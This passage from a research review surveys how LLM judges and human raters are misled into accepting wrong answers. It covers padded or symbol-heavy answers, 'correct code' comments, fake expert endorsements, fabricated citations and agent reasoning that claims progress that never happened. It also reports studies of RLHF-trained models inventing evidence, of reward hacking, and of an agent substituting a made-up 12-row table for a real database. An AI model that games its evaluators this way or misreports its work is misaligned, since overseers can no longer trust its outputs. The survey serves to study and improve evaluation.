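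Whether a text supported its answer mattered more than how strongly it did so. Cai and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain justifications averaged 0.70 and chains of thought 0.49, while both controls were close to zero. Chains of thought still lowered the CRR slightly more than plain justifications did. Three models also rated how persuasive each technique's wording was, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the fall in CRR. Arguments built on threats lowered it by 15.2 points and arguments dense with information by 14.4.

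Not knowing the answer only partly explains the effect. Cai and colleagues also tested judges on 70 easy questions, each paired with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges got 93.2% of these questions right when they answered them directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 7.2 points. The effect is about half as large as on the main set, so being able to answer the question seems to protect judges partly. Because this set contains no correct candidate answers, it can't show whether explanations make judges more lenient overall or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

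Two judges did not become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers unaided and between 63.5% and 67.7% with plausible explanations. Its c rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so it hardly responded to the content. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions correctly and was still misled, so superior knowledge doesn't explain why Pro did not become more lenient. Pro may have benefited from some reasoning before its verdict. Cai and colleagues set every judge to the least reasoning its provider allowed, and that minimum was higher for Pro than for the other proprietary judges.

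GPT-5.6 Luna became more discerning instead. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, 0.36 with persuasive arguments and 0.22 with chains of thought, but it also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contains no information about the answer. Part of the gain may come from Luna's unusually poor baseline, since its d' without any text was only about 0.17, close to guessing. On the photograph questions, Luna was misled as well.

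### When a justification exposes an error

JUPE's explanations added little for a judge that could already see the image. A mathematical derivation can add more, because it contains steps that the judge would otherwise have to work out. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

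Their measure, v_bal, starts from the rater's verdict on the bare answer. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether that first verdict was right. The rater then judges the answers again with the justification in view, and v_bal is the average of its accuracy in the four groups:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Of the wrong answers that the rater rejected at first, v_TN is the share it still rejects after reading the justification. A low v_TN means that justifications often lead raters to accept wrong answers they had first rejected. As with balanced accuracy, a rater that accepts everything scores only 0.5.

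Zhu and colleagues tested people and models on 40 answers to competition maths problems. Nineteen undergraduates judged the bare answers with 83.6% accuracy and the answers with justifications with 80.9%, a gap of about four verdicts, so the justifications had no clear effect on them. Three small LLM raters that had to reply immediately rose from 55.0% on bare answers to 84.8% with justifications. This gain looks larger than it would on ordinary answers, because Zhu and colleagues chose half of the items for having wrong immediate verdicts on the bare answer. When the LLM raters could reason briefly first, they reached 85.0% without justifications and 90.8% with them. A justification can therefore substitute for reasoning that a judge has no room to do, and it can still improve accuracy when the judge does reason.

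Justifications helped the raters less when a better model wrote them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Tulu3.1-8B got 63% of the questions right and DeepSeek-V3 got 83%. Of the wrong answers that the raters had correctly rejected without justifications, they still rejected 83.5% of Tulu's after reading its justifications, but only 27.5% of DeepSeek's. The raters reasoned before judging answers only when there was no justification, which may lower both figures, but the procedure was the same for both models. Tu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 led strong judges to drop correct rejections.

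Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu through its training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters preferred, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 65.9% to 82.2%, but its justifications became less useful for catching errors. Among the wrong answers that raters had first accepted, the share they rejected after seeing the justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which hides cues to the wrong ones. Alternatively, the improved model may have failed mainly on harder questions, where errors are difficult to see in any style. Grouping the answers by the rater's first verdict only partly controls for difficulty.

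Rewriting the justifications helped when it added information that the originals lacked. On maths, comparing an answer with other answers by the same model and marking the points where they disagreed raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, a stronger model had to check each claim and label the false ones. Numbered steps, formal prose and simpler wording all lowered v_bal on GSM8K for each of the three models tested. Rewriting uncertain answers in a hesitant tone did little, because the models' own confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

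### People are swayed too

Human raters also accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is designed to approximate human approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

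Training barely improved the models' correctness, but the evaluators approved their output more often. Wen and colleagues measured false-positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

- With a reward model built from earlier human verdicts on the same kind of question, the evaluators' FPR rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.
- With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.
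- For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one passage it made up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

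The cause of the change is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. On the passage questions, the model saw only a fragment of each passage during training and the reward model saw none of it, so the reward model had little to reward except a convincing argument. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the faults in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. Their criticism weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the evaluators' verdicts still show that people given a few minutes accept wrong answers more often when the argument is coherent.

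In an older experiment, *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in context. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, but there was no gain (−1.3) among those with degrees in maths, science or technology. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training give the equation credit because they cannot evaluate it, but did not test this.

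Eriksson's readers are only a partial parallel to LLM judges. They rewarded content that had nothing to do with the abstract, whereas JUPE's judges penalized explanations that did not fit the answer. Wen and colleagues' passage task, in which wrong answers came with coherent support, is the closer parallel.

### Where the leniency may come from

No experiment described so far traces a judge's leniency to a cause in its training. The evidence on causes is indirect, and most of it concerns a related problem, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

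Human preference data is the longest-suspected cause of this leniency. Developers train a preference model to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its output as the reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing corrections with polished answers that agreed with the mistaken user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

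The gap between bare and explained corrections fits the idea that preference models reward developed arguments. But the bare corrections differed from the agreeing answers in length and polish as well as truth, so we can't attribute the 95% to any one of these differences.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker signal when they re-examined three human preference datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. So whether human preferences train models to agree depends on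 who gives them and under what instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on rewards from an LLM judge. When the judge's rubric stressed values such as empathy or supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the rubric played those values down. Part of a judge's leniency may therefore come from its instructions, as with the "supportive teacher" prompt in *SLMJury*.

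JUPE's judges had no user to agree with, so a tendency to agree with users cannot directly explain their leniency. A simpler conjecture is that models have learned from ordinary text, where most coherent explanations support correct answers, and so may treat an explanation they cannot check as weak evidence for the answer. Another is that the candidate pulls the judge's own solution towards it (anchoring). Testing the same model as a judge before and after preference training, on fixed answers with and without explanations, would show how much of the leniency that training adds.

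## Formal notation, needless complexity and missing steps

Symbols in place of words, a formal tone, or unnecessary machinery can make an answer look rigorous without improving its argument. These features sway some judges, but the evidence does not show that symbols persuade judges in general. Extra length and superfluous material make several judges more lenient, while a polished tone has little measured effect. Judges seem to catch errors in symbols more easily than errors in words, and they are worst at noticing what an argument leaves out.

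No experiment seems to have isolated notation by giving judges the same wrong argument once in symbols and once in plain language. Eriksson's experiment with a meaningless equation comes close, but his readers were people. The nearest tests on LLM judges use program code.

### Code that does no work

A researcher can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected human solutions to 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. They removed all comments and asked six judges whether each program was correct. The judges could reason step by step first but had no reference solution or test results.

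One alteration added a dummy function, which the program defines but never calls. The dummy functions came from accepted solutions to other problems, so they were sound code but irrelevant to the task. Across C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, adding a single dummy function lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs by 3 to 7 points and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2 to 5 points. For wrong programs, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 4.1 points in Python but rose by 4.5 points in Java.

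Moon and colleagues then added more dummy functions, testing only one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one language, Python. This time the direction of the effect was clear. The table gives the acceptance rates and the d' and c calculated from them.

| Dummy functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
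| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 1.2 | −0.7 |

With eight useless functions added, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs, and it was no better or worse at telling wrong programs from right ones. Plausible explanations had the same effect on JUPE's judges. But the eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of length. Adding neutral comments of the same length instead would have helped to separate the two.

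Another alteration replaced variable names such as "total_sum" with 24 random letters. People find such code harder to read. Yet GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B accepted more wrong programs in 15 of the 16 combinations of judge and language. Claude's increase was the largest, at 8 to 13 points. (A comment declaring the code correct swayed judges more than either alteration.)

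Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long variable names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. GPT-4o may instead have missed more bugs because the names no longer showed what each quantity was for. It accepted 2 to 8 points more of the wrong programs but about as many correct ones as before, so its d' fell in all four languages, for example from 1.4 to 1.2 in Java. Claude's results fit Moon and colleagues' explanation better, because it also accepted 3 to 9 points more of the correct programs.

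On Python programs, random one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and its leniency grew with name length up to 48 letters. Two-letter names add little to a program's length, so program length can't be the only cause.

### A polished tone and a longer answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested tone and length on ordinary prose. They paired a correct answer with a flawed one for 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science, logic, maths and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, planting one error in each, and seven judges picked the better answer in each pair.

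For the polished version, GPT-4o rewrote the answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping the facts and staying within 20% of the original length. Polishing changed the judges' choices in only 2% to 9% of pairs. For the padded version, GPT-4o roughly doubled the length of the flawed answer and left the correct one unchanged. Padding changed 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, 33% of GPT-4o's and 41% of GPT-4o-mini's.

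However, this comparison may understate the effect of tone. Both answers were polished, so any advantage from polish could cancel out, whereas only the wrong answer was padded. Polishing only the flawed answer would better test whether an authoritative tone can persuade judges to accept an error.

Li and colleagues also report results on a harder subset of 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly on both the plain and the polished version of 37% of these, but on both the plain and the padded version of only 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on both measures. These scores count questions that a judge got wrong even in the plain version, so GPT-4o's 37% does not mainly reflect a weakness for polish. Both comparisons use the same plain version, though, so the further drop to 20% suggests that padding misled GPT-4o more often than polish did.

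Padding does not sway every system. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added meaningless text to written responses and found that this did not raise the scores from an LLM-based scoring system. Repeating the whole response lowered the score. Certain formulaic phrases raised scores, but only by 0.16 of a standard deviation.

### Errors in symbols and errors in words

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found that symbols made errors less likely to slip past judges, the opposite of what we would expect if symbols impressed them. The study started with 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges read the solution up to that point and said whether the step followed. They also judged the original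 step.

| Judge | Faulty steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faulty steps, but only because it was stricter. Its d' (calculated here from the two rates) is almost the same as GPT-4.1's. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, was best at telling faulty steps from sound ones.

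Mittal and Arike then compared the faulty steps that o4-mini caught with those it missed. The caught steps had a higher density of maths symbols (0.235, compared with 0.139) and more often contained fractions, roots and sums. The missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". Both kinds were about twelve words long. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, its reasoning tended to contain phrases such as "directly follows" and "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike conclude that a symbolic step gives the judge something definite to check against the earlier steps, while a step in words can pass if it sounds plausible.

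That reading is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from about 36 missed steps and one judge, and the solutions differed in many ways besides notation. The type of error may matter more than the symbols. The judge caught 93% to 95% of the faults that swapped a number or an operator, but only 81% of those that reworded the step more freely. Some missed steps may not have been wrong, since a step that begins with "let" often introduces a choice, and a different choice can be equally valid. Short steps are also easy to check. A page of dense algebra, which C2-Faith did not test, could have the opposite effect.

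Judges had more trouble locating the error in an argument. When they read a whole solution and had to name the faulty step, they identified it correctly 56% to 68% of the time. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions.

CALM's fallacy test shows a similar gap between noticing a fault and naming it. A model rewrote the reasoning in an answer to be "completely chaotic and incorrect" but kept the final result. Judges compared this answer with another one before and after the change. Ye and colleagues found that ChatGPT made the same choice both times in 91.7% of cases, and Claude 3.5 in 98.5%. But a stable choice isn't necessarily a good one. If the rewritten answer was already the worse of the two, the judge had no reason to switch, but if it was the better one, a judge that stuck with it may have overlooked the fallacies.

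In a second, more direct test, Ye and colleagues asked two models to identify which bias an altered comparison contained. GPT-4-Turbo recognised the fallacies in 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 46%, although both recognised needless length at least 90% of the time. They rarely reported that nothing was wrong, and usually named a different bias when they missed a fallacy. The fallacies were deliberately crude, so subtler ones would presumably be harder to identify.

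### Steps that are missing

To notice a gap, a judge has to work out what is missing. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and either deleted a required calculation or added a plausible fact that the problem did not contain. Four judges then said whether the answer followed. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge rejected.

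| Judge | Intact solution | Step deleted | Fact fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

Madiraju expected judges to be more lenient toward fabricated facts than toward missing steps, but the largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, was stricter on fabricated facts. It accepted most solutions with either flaw, rejecting 29.3% of those with a fabricated fact and only 4.7% of those with a missing step. A judge can compare a fabricated fact with the problem, which it can't do with a missing step.

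The judges were asked whether the answer follows, and a reader who can fill in one line of arithmetic may fairly say yes. The figures for deleted steps therefore do not show that judges accept bad reasoning. The smallest Qwen model accepted nearly everything, so we cannot use its results to isolate the effect of missing steps.

C2-Faith avoids the first problem by asking about completeness directly. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from their sound solutions and had the judges rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which was shown the missing steps, gave the same solutions an average of 2.2. GPT-4.1 is itself a model, so it is uncertain exactly how much the judges overrated the solutions. But their ratings also fell too slowly as more steps were deleted, dropping by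 0.6 to 0.9 points between the lightest and heaviest deletions, while GPT-4.1's dropped by 1.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most lenient judge of missing steps, although it was the strictest when judging single steps.

For one of their planted errors, Li and colleagues removed an essential qualification from an answer, such as a medical contraindication or a legal exception. The table compares each judge's success on these pairs with its success on fabricated facts and its tendency to favor padded answers.

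| Judge | Choices changed by padding | Correct choice, fabricated fact | Correct choice, missing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 67% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 91% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 97% | 86% |

The judge least swayed by padding did worst on pairs with a missing qualification, and the three most swayed were among the best. A likely reason is that removing a qualification shortens an answer, so a judge that prefers longer answers would choose correctly without noticing the gap. Li and colleagues did not test this, but the results on their second hard set are consistent with it. For that set, Gemini 2.5 Pro added one or two true statements to each flawed answer and a minor flaw to each correct one. On the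 30 pairs with a missing qualification, the seven judges chose correctly between 33% and 57% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and GPT-4o-mini fell from 95% to 52%. The minor flaws also made these pairs harder, so length may not be the only cause.

### Grading whole proofs

Written proofs use notation and a formal tone, can have missing steps, and often have no final answer that a judge could check instead. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-based contest for secondary-school students. Human experts graded the attempts out of 42 points. Three LLM judges then graded them using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded attempt.

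Petrov and colleagues compared the scores that experts and LLM judges gave to eleven models' attempts. On average, the experts gave 4.6 points, o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. For o3-mini's own attempts, the experts gave 0.9 points and o3-mini gave 19.5. The eleven models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and they often called essential steps trivial. The study found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 frequently awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

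Presentation may also have affected the scores. The experts gave Flash-Thinking 1.8 points and QwQ 1.2, but o3-mini, as judge, gave them 10.5 and 23.8. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler write-ups were easier for the judge to follow than Flash-Thinking's, which often mixed several attempts. If so, a tidy proof helped more than a sophisticated-looking one, but nobody tested this by rewriting the same proof in both styles.

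Those judges date from early 2025, but some newer ones are also generous. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs at university level. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's mean scores were up to 0.18 higher than the experts', and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 higher. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, so even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed more than two-thirds of those they failed. Gonzalez and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes rewards persuasive language that lacks logical soundness. The scores alone can't confirm this, because a judge that missed errors for any other reason would also score proofs too highly.

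In a more controlled test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the same 2025 olympiad problems and added errors that should cost a set number of the seven points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 on the 48 edited proofs. The LLM judges stayed below 0.70 when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

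Some judges were too lenient and others too harsh. Given the scheme and solution, and taking the most common of 16 grades, Kimi K2.5 overgraded by 2.2 points on average, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undergraded by 0.6. On a similar set of machine-edited proofs, Qwen3.5-27B, run without its reasoning phase, overgraded by 1.5 points with the scheme and solution and undergraded by 3.4 without them. One explanation for the overgrading is that an edited proof closely resembles the correct one, so a judge that mainly compares the two texts will tend to rate it highly.

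*BadScientist* (2025) applies the idea to research papers, using an agent that writes them without running any experiments. Its tactics include hiding gaps in proofs and using statistics to give a false appearance of rigor. LLM reviewers, calibrated on data from a real machine-learning conference, then assess the papers. A reviewer that accepts one has missed invented results as well as any gaps in the proofs, so the acceptance can't be attributed to the formal content alone.

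Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable picture in *RefGrader*. They graded 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro in detail and found that models could reliably flag incorrect ones, even when the errors were subtle, but were weaker at deciding how much partial credit to give. Some of the inflation in the olympiad scores may therefore come from overly generous partial credit, not from judges mistaking unsound proofs for valid ones. That distinction matters for a benchmark that counts only complete proofs, but it matters less in training, where giving an unsound proof three points can still teach a policy to write more of them.

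## Statements that the answer has been checked

A two-word comment, "correct code", swayed Moon and colleagues' judges more than useless functions or scrambled variable names did. The comment doesn't describe a check or give the judge anything to examine. Candidate answers can also claim that an expert validated them, or describe a check or a success that never happened. Researchers have tested these statements on different tasks and found effects of very different sizes.

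### "This is correct"

Moon and colleagues put the comment at the top of both correct and wrong programs and left the code unchanged. The table shows the acceptance rates for Java programs without and with the comment, along with the d' and c calculated from them.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.2% → 34.5% | 61.7% → 79.3% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 0.4 → −0.2 |
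| GPT-4o | 36.7% → 49.0% | 86.5% → 91.8% | 1.4 → 1.4 | −0.4 → −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.8% → 42.0% | 82.7% → 89.7% | 1.5 → 1.5 | −0.2 → −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.0% → 42.0% | 54.8% → 79.9% | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.3 → −0.3 |

Moon and colleagues report these results as accuracy, which for wrong programs is the share that the judge rejects. Claude's accuracy on wrong programs fell from 84.8% to 65.5% and GPT-4o's from 63.3% to 51.0%, while their accuracy on correct programs rose by 17.6 and 5.3 points. Most of the effect is therefore that the judges accept more programs, whether correct or wrong. Half of the programs were wrong, so the two changes nearly cancel for Claude, whose overall accuracy fell from 73% to 72%. Llama's rose from 66% to 69%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs.

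The comment raised acceptance of wrong programs by 7 to 25 points, and of correct ones by 5 to 34 points, in all 16 combinations of these four judges with C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

Moon and colleagues suggest that such a comment may lead a judge to skip its analysis of the code or do it superficially. Judging by the Java figures, Claude seems instead to have analysed the code about as well as before and counted the comment in favour of any program it was attached to. If Claude had accepted a fixed share of programs without analysing them and judged the rest as before, that share would have to be 23% to explain the rise in wrong acceptances. Claude would then have accepted about 70% of the correct programs, but it accepted 79%.

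All six judges in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on 2026 models. The closest newer test concerns assertive wording. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions, so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer in 99.0% of the pairs, Google's Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

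Yin and colleagues report no results for the original pairs, so it is unclear how many choices the wording changed. It cannot have made Claude choose wrongly in more than 1% of pairs. That is reassuring, but the task was easier than Moon and colleagues'. Each judge saw the correct answer beside the wrong one, and a strong model can often answer such factual questions unaided. It is still unknown whether a 2026 judge would discount a claim of correctness attached to a single program that it finds hard to analyse.

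### "An expert validated this"

Moon and colleagues also tested comments implying that an expert had written the program. Across the same 16 combinations, these changed acceptance of wrong programs by −4.5 to +4.3 points, averaging about zero. Comments implying that a beginner had written the program had a larger effect. With them, Claude accepted 9 to 19 points fewer of the correct programs and 4 to 9 points fewer of the wrong ones. Judges may give more weight to an admission of inexperience than to a claim of expertise, which would be sensible, since a candidate has little reason to pretend to be a beginner.

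A claim that an expert checked an answer should count for more than a claim that an expert wrote it, because experts can still write bugs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested how a claim of expert checking affects judges' scores in maths. GPT-4o wrote solutions containing errors in calculation, logic or notation for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, and human annotators reviewed them. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence. One of the seven types of sentence stated that a mathematics expert had validated the solution. Others included flattery, appeals to pity and a claim that most people agreed with the solution.

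Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for four judges on the six benchmarks, which makes 24 average scores for each type of sentence. The expert claim raised 18 of these scores, by an average of 2.49%. Including the six that fell, the average change is an increase of about 1.5%, or roughly 0.05 points on a solution that scores 3.5 out of 5. Most of this increase comes from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four judges, and without it the average is about 0.4%. The expert claim lowered GPT-4o's scores on five of the six benchmarks.

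An average over increases alone is positive even for a sentence that has no effect, because some scores rise by chance. For example, Hwang and colleagues report that the claim of majority agreement raised 11 of the 24 scores, by an average of 1.41%. Over all 24, it lowered scores by an average of about 0.7%, mainly because GPT-4o marked the solutions down by 2.6% to 6.5%.

The headline figure, that persuasive language inflates scores by up to 8%, is the largest of the 168 changes in the same results. It comes from GPT-3.5 on 40 contest questions, where a sentence about the judge's own past verdicts raised the average score from 3.88 to 4.19. The largest of so many noisy numbers will be high partly by luck, and it is a poor guide to the effect on a typical judge.

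The expert claim had somewhat more influence in two other settings. When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, adding the claim to one side raised that side's wins from 36% to 41%. Most of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 19%, while the other side's wins fell from 41% to 40%. Combining the expert claim with the sentence about past verdicts raised the same judge's scores by 5.5% to 9.7%, compared with 0.4% to 2.2% for the expert claim alone. This combination isn't representative, because Hwang and colleagues publish only the ten strongest of the 21 possible pairings.

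Every solution in the main experiment was flawed, so the scores can't show whether the sentences made judges worse at telling good solutions from bad ones. The experiment also had no neutral sentence to control for the effect of extra text alone.

On 2026 judges, fabricated references have a much larger effect than these endorsements. In another of Yin and colleagues' tests, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, and the correct one had no embellishment. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is close to guessing. Results for the original pairs are again missing, but the questions came from the same source as those in the wording test, where the judges scored 92% to 99%. Hard questions therefore can't explain most of the gap. (When the wrong answer to a maths problem had equations and step headings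 and the correct one was plain text, the judges scored 91% to 98%.)

Anyone with a search engine can look up a citation but not an unnamed expert's approval. A judge that cannot search can confirm neither, yet the citation appears to be far more persuasive.

### When the judge can investigate for itself

Some judges can use tools to run code, query a database or open the files that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) has worked on. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such judges a note falsely stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached a confident verdict. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, and the agents' tasks included repairing software and reorganising files and databases.

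Each judge first graded every run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the run three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. In the worst combination of judge and task set, the note overturned 40% of the correct verdicts. Across all five task sets, it overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. The higher rate for wrong verdicts means that the judge's own evidence still had some influence.

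In one example, an agent had to analyse a company database of 300,024 employees, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. Without a note vouching for the work, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work as 25% complete. When a note falsely said that an expert had found the work complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95%. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample data, but called this a minor concern.

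Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to classify the overturned verdicts. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' cases, the judge investigated properly and stated the right conclusion in its own words, then reversed its verdict to match the note. The open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

To find out which part of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues varied its wording and had Sonnet 4.6 mark which types of error a failed run contained. Stating that errors were present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for them. Confident wording had more effect than tentative wording, and an opinion attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to another LLM judge. Naming a source without asserting anything had no more effect than a placebo of the same length.

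Two details limit how far this applies to a policy that vouches for its own answers. Brown and colleagues put the note in the judge's instructions, where a policy cannot normally write. When they inserted it into the middle of the agent's record, which the policy writes, the effect was about half as large. On four of the five task sets, notes that reported failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes that reported success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

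It is reasonable for a judge to consider an expert's verdict, since real reviews in a judge's instructions are usually honest and a good judge should change its mind when a better-informed reviewer disagrees. The error is giving the verdict too much weight. In another example, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the right database table, then failed the run out of deference to the expert. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which studied judges of code, likewise reports that accuracy rose sharply when cues in the prompt, such as appeals to authority, agreed with the truth and collapsed when they did not.

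### Success that never happened

A judge that grades an agent often reads the agent's thoughts at each step, along with its actions and screenshots of the results. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how judges grade when the thoughts misreport the actions and results. The experiment used 800 records of agents doing 659 tasks on websites, such as booking a room or finding a product. A language model rewrote the thoughts, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine judges that can read images then decided whether each run had succeeded.

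Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style of the agent's thoughts, making them sound either confident or slow and careful, with explicit self-checks. The other three added false content by inventing progress, blaming website problems that had not occurred, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it.

Invented progress raised the FPR the most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V. The confident style raised it by 5 to 10 points, and the careful style had the least effect.

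The widely quoted result that manipulated reasoning inflates FPRs by up to 90% refers to a relative increase. An FPR that goes from 10% to 19% has risen by 90%, but by only 9 percentage points. Dividing the increase in points by the relative increase gives the FPR before the rewriting, which makes the judges easier to compare. The GPT-4o rows below are for invented progress, and the other two are from the comparison in which the thoughts blamed the website.

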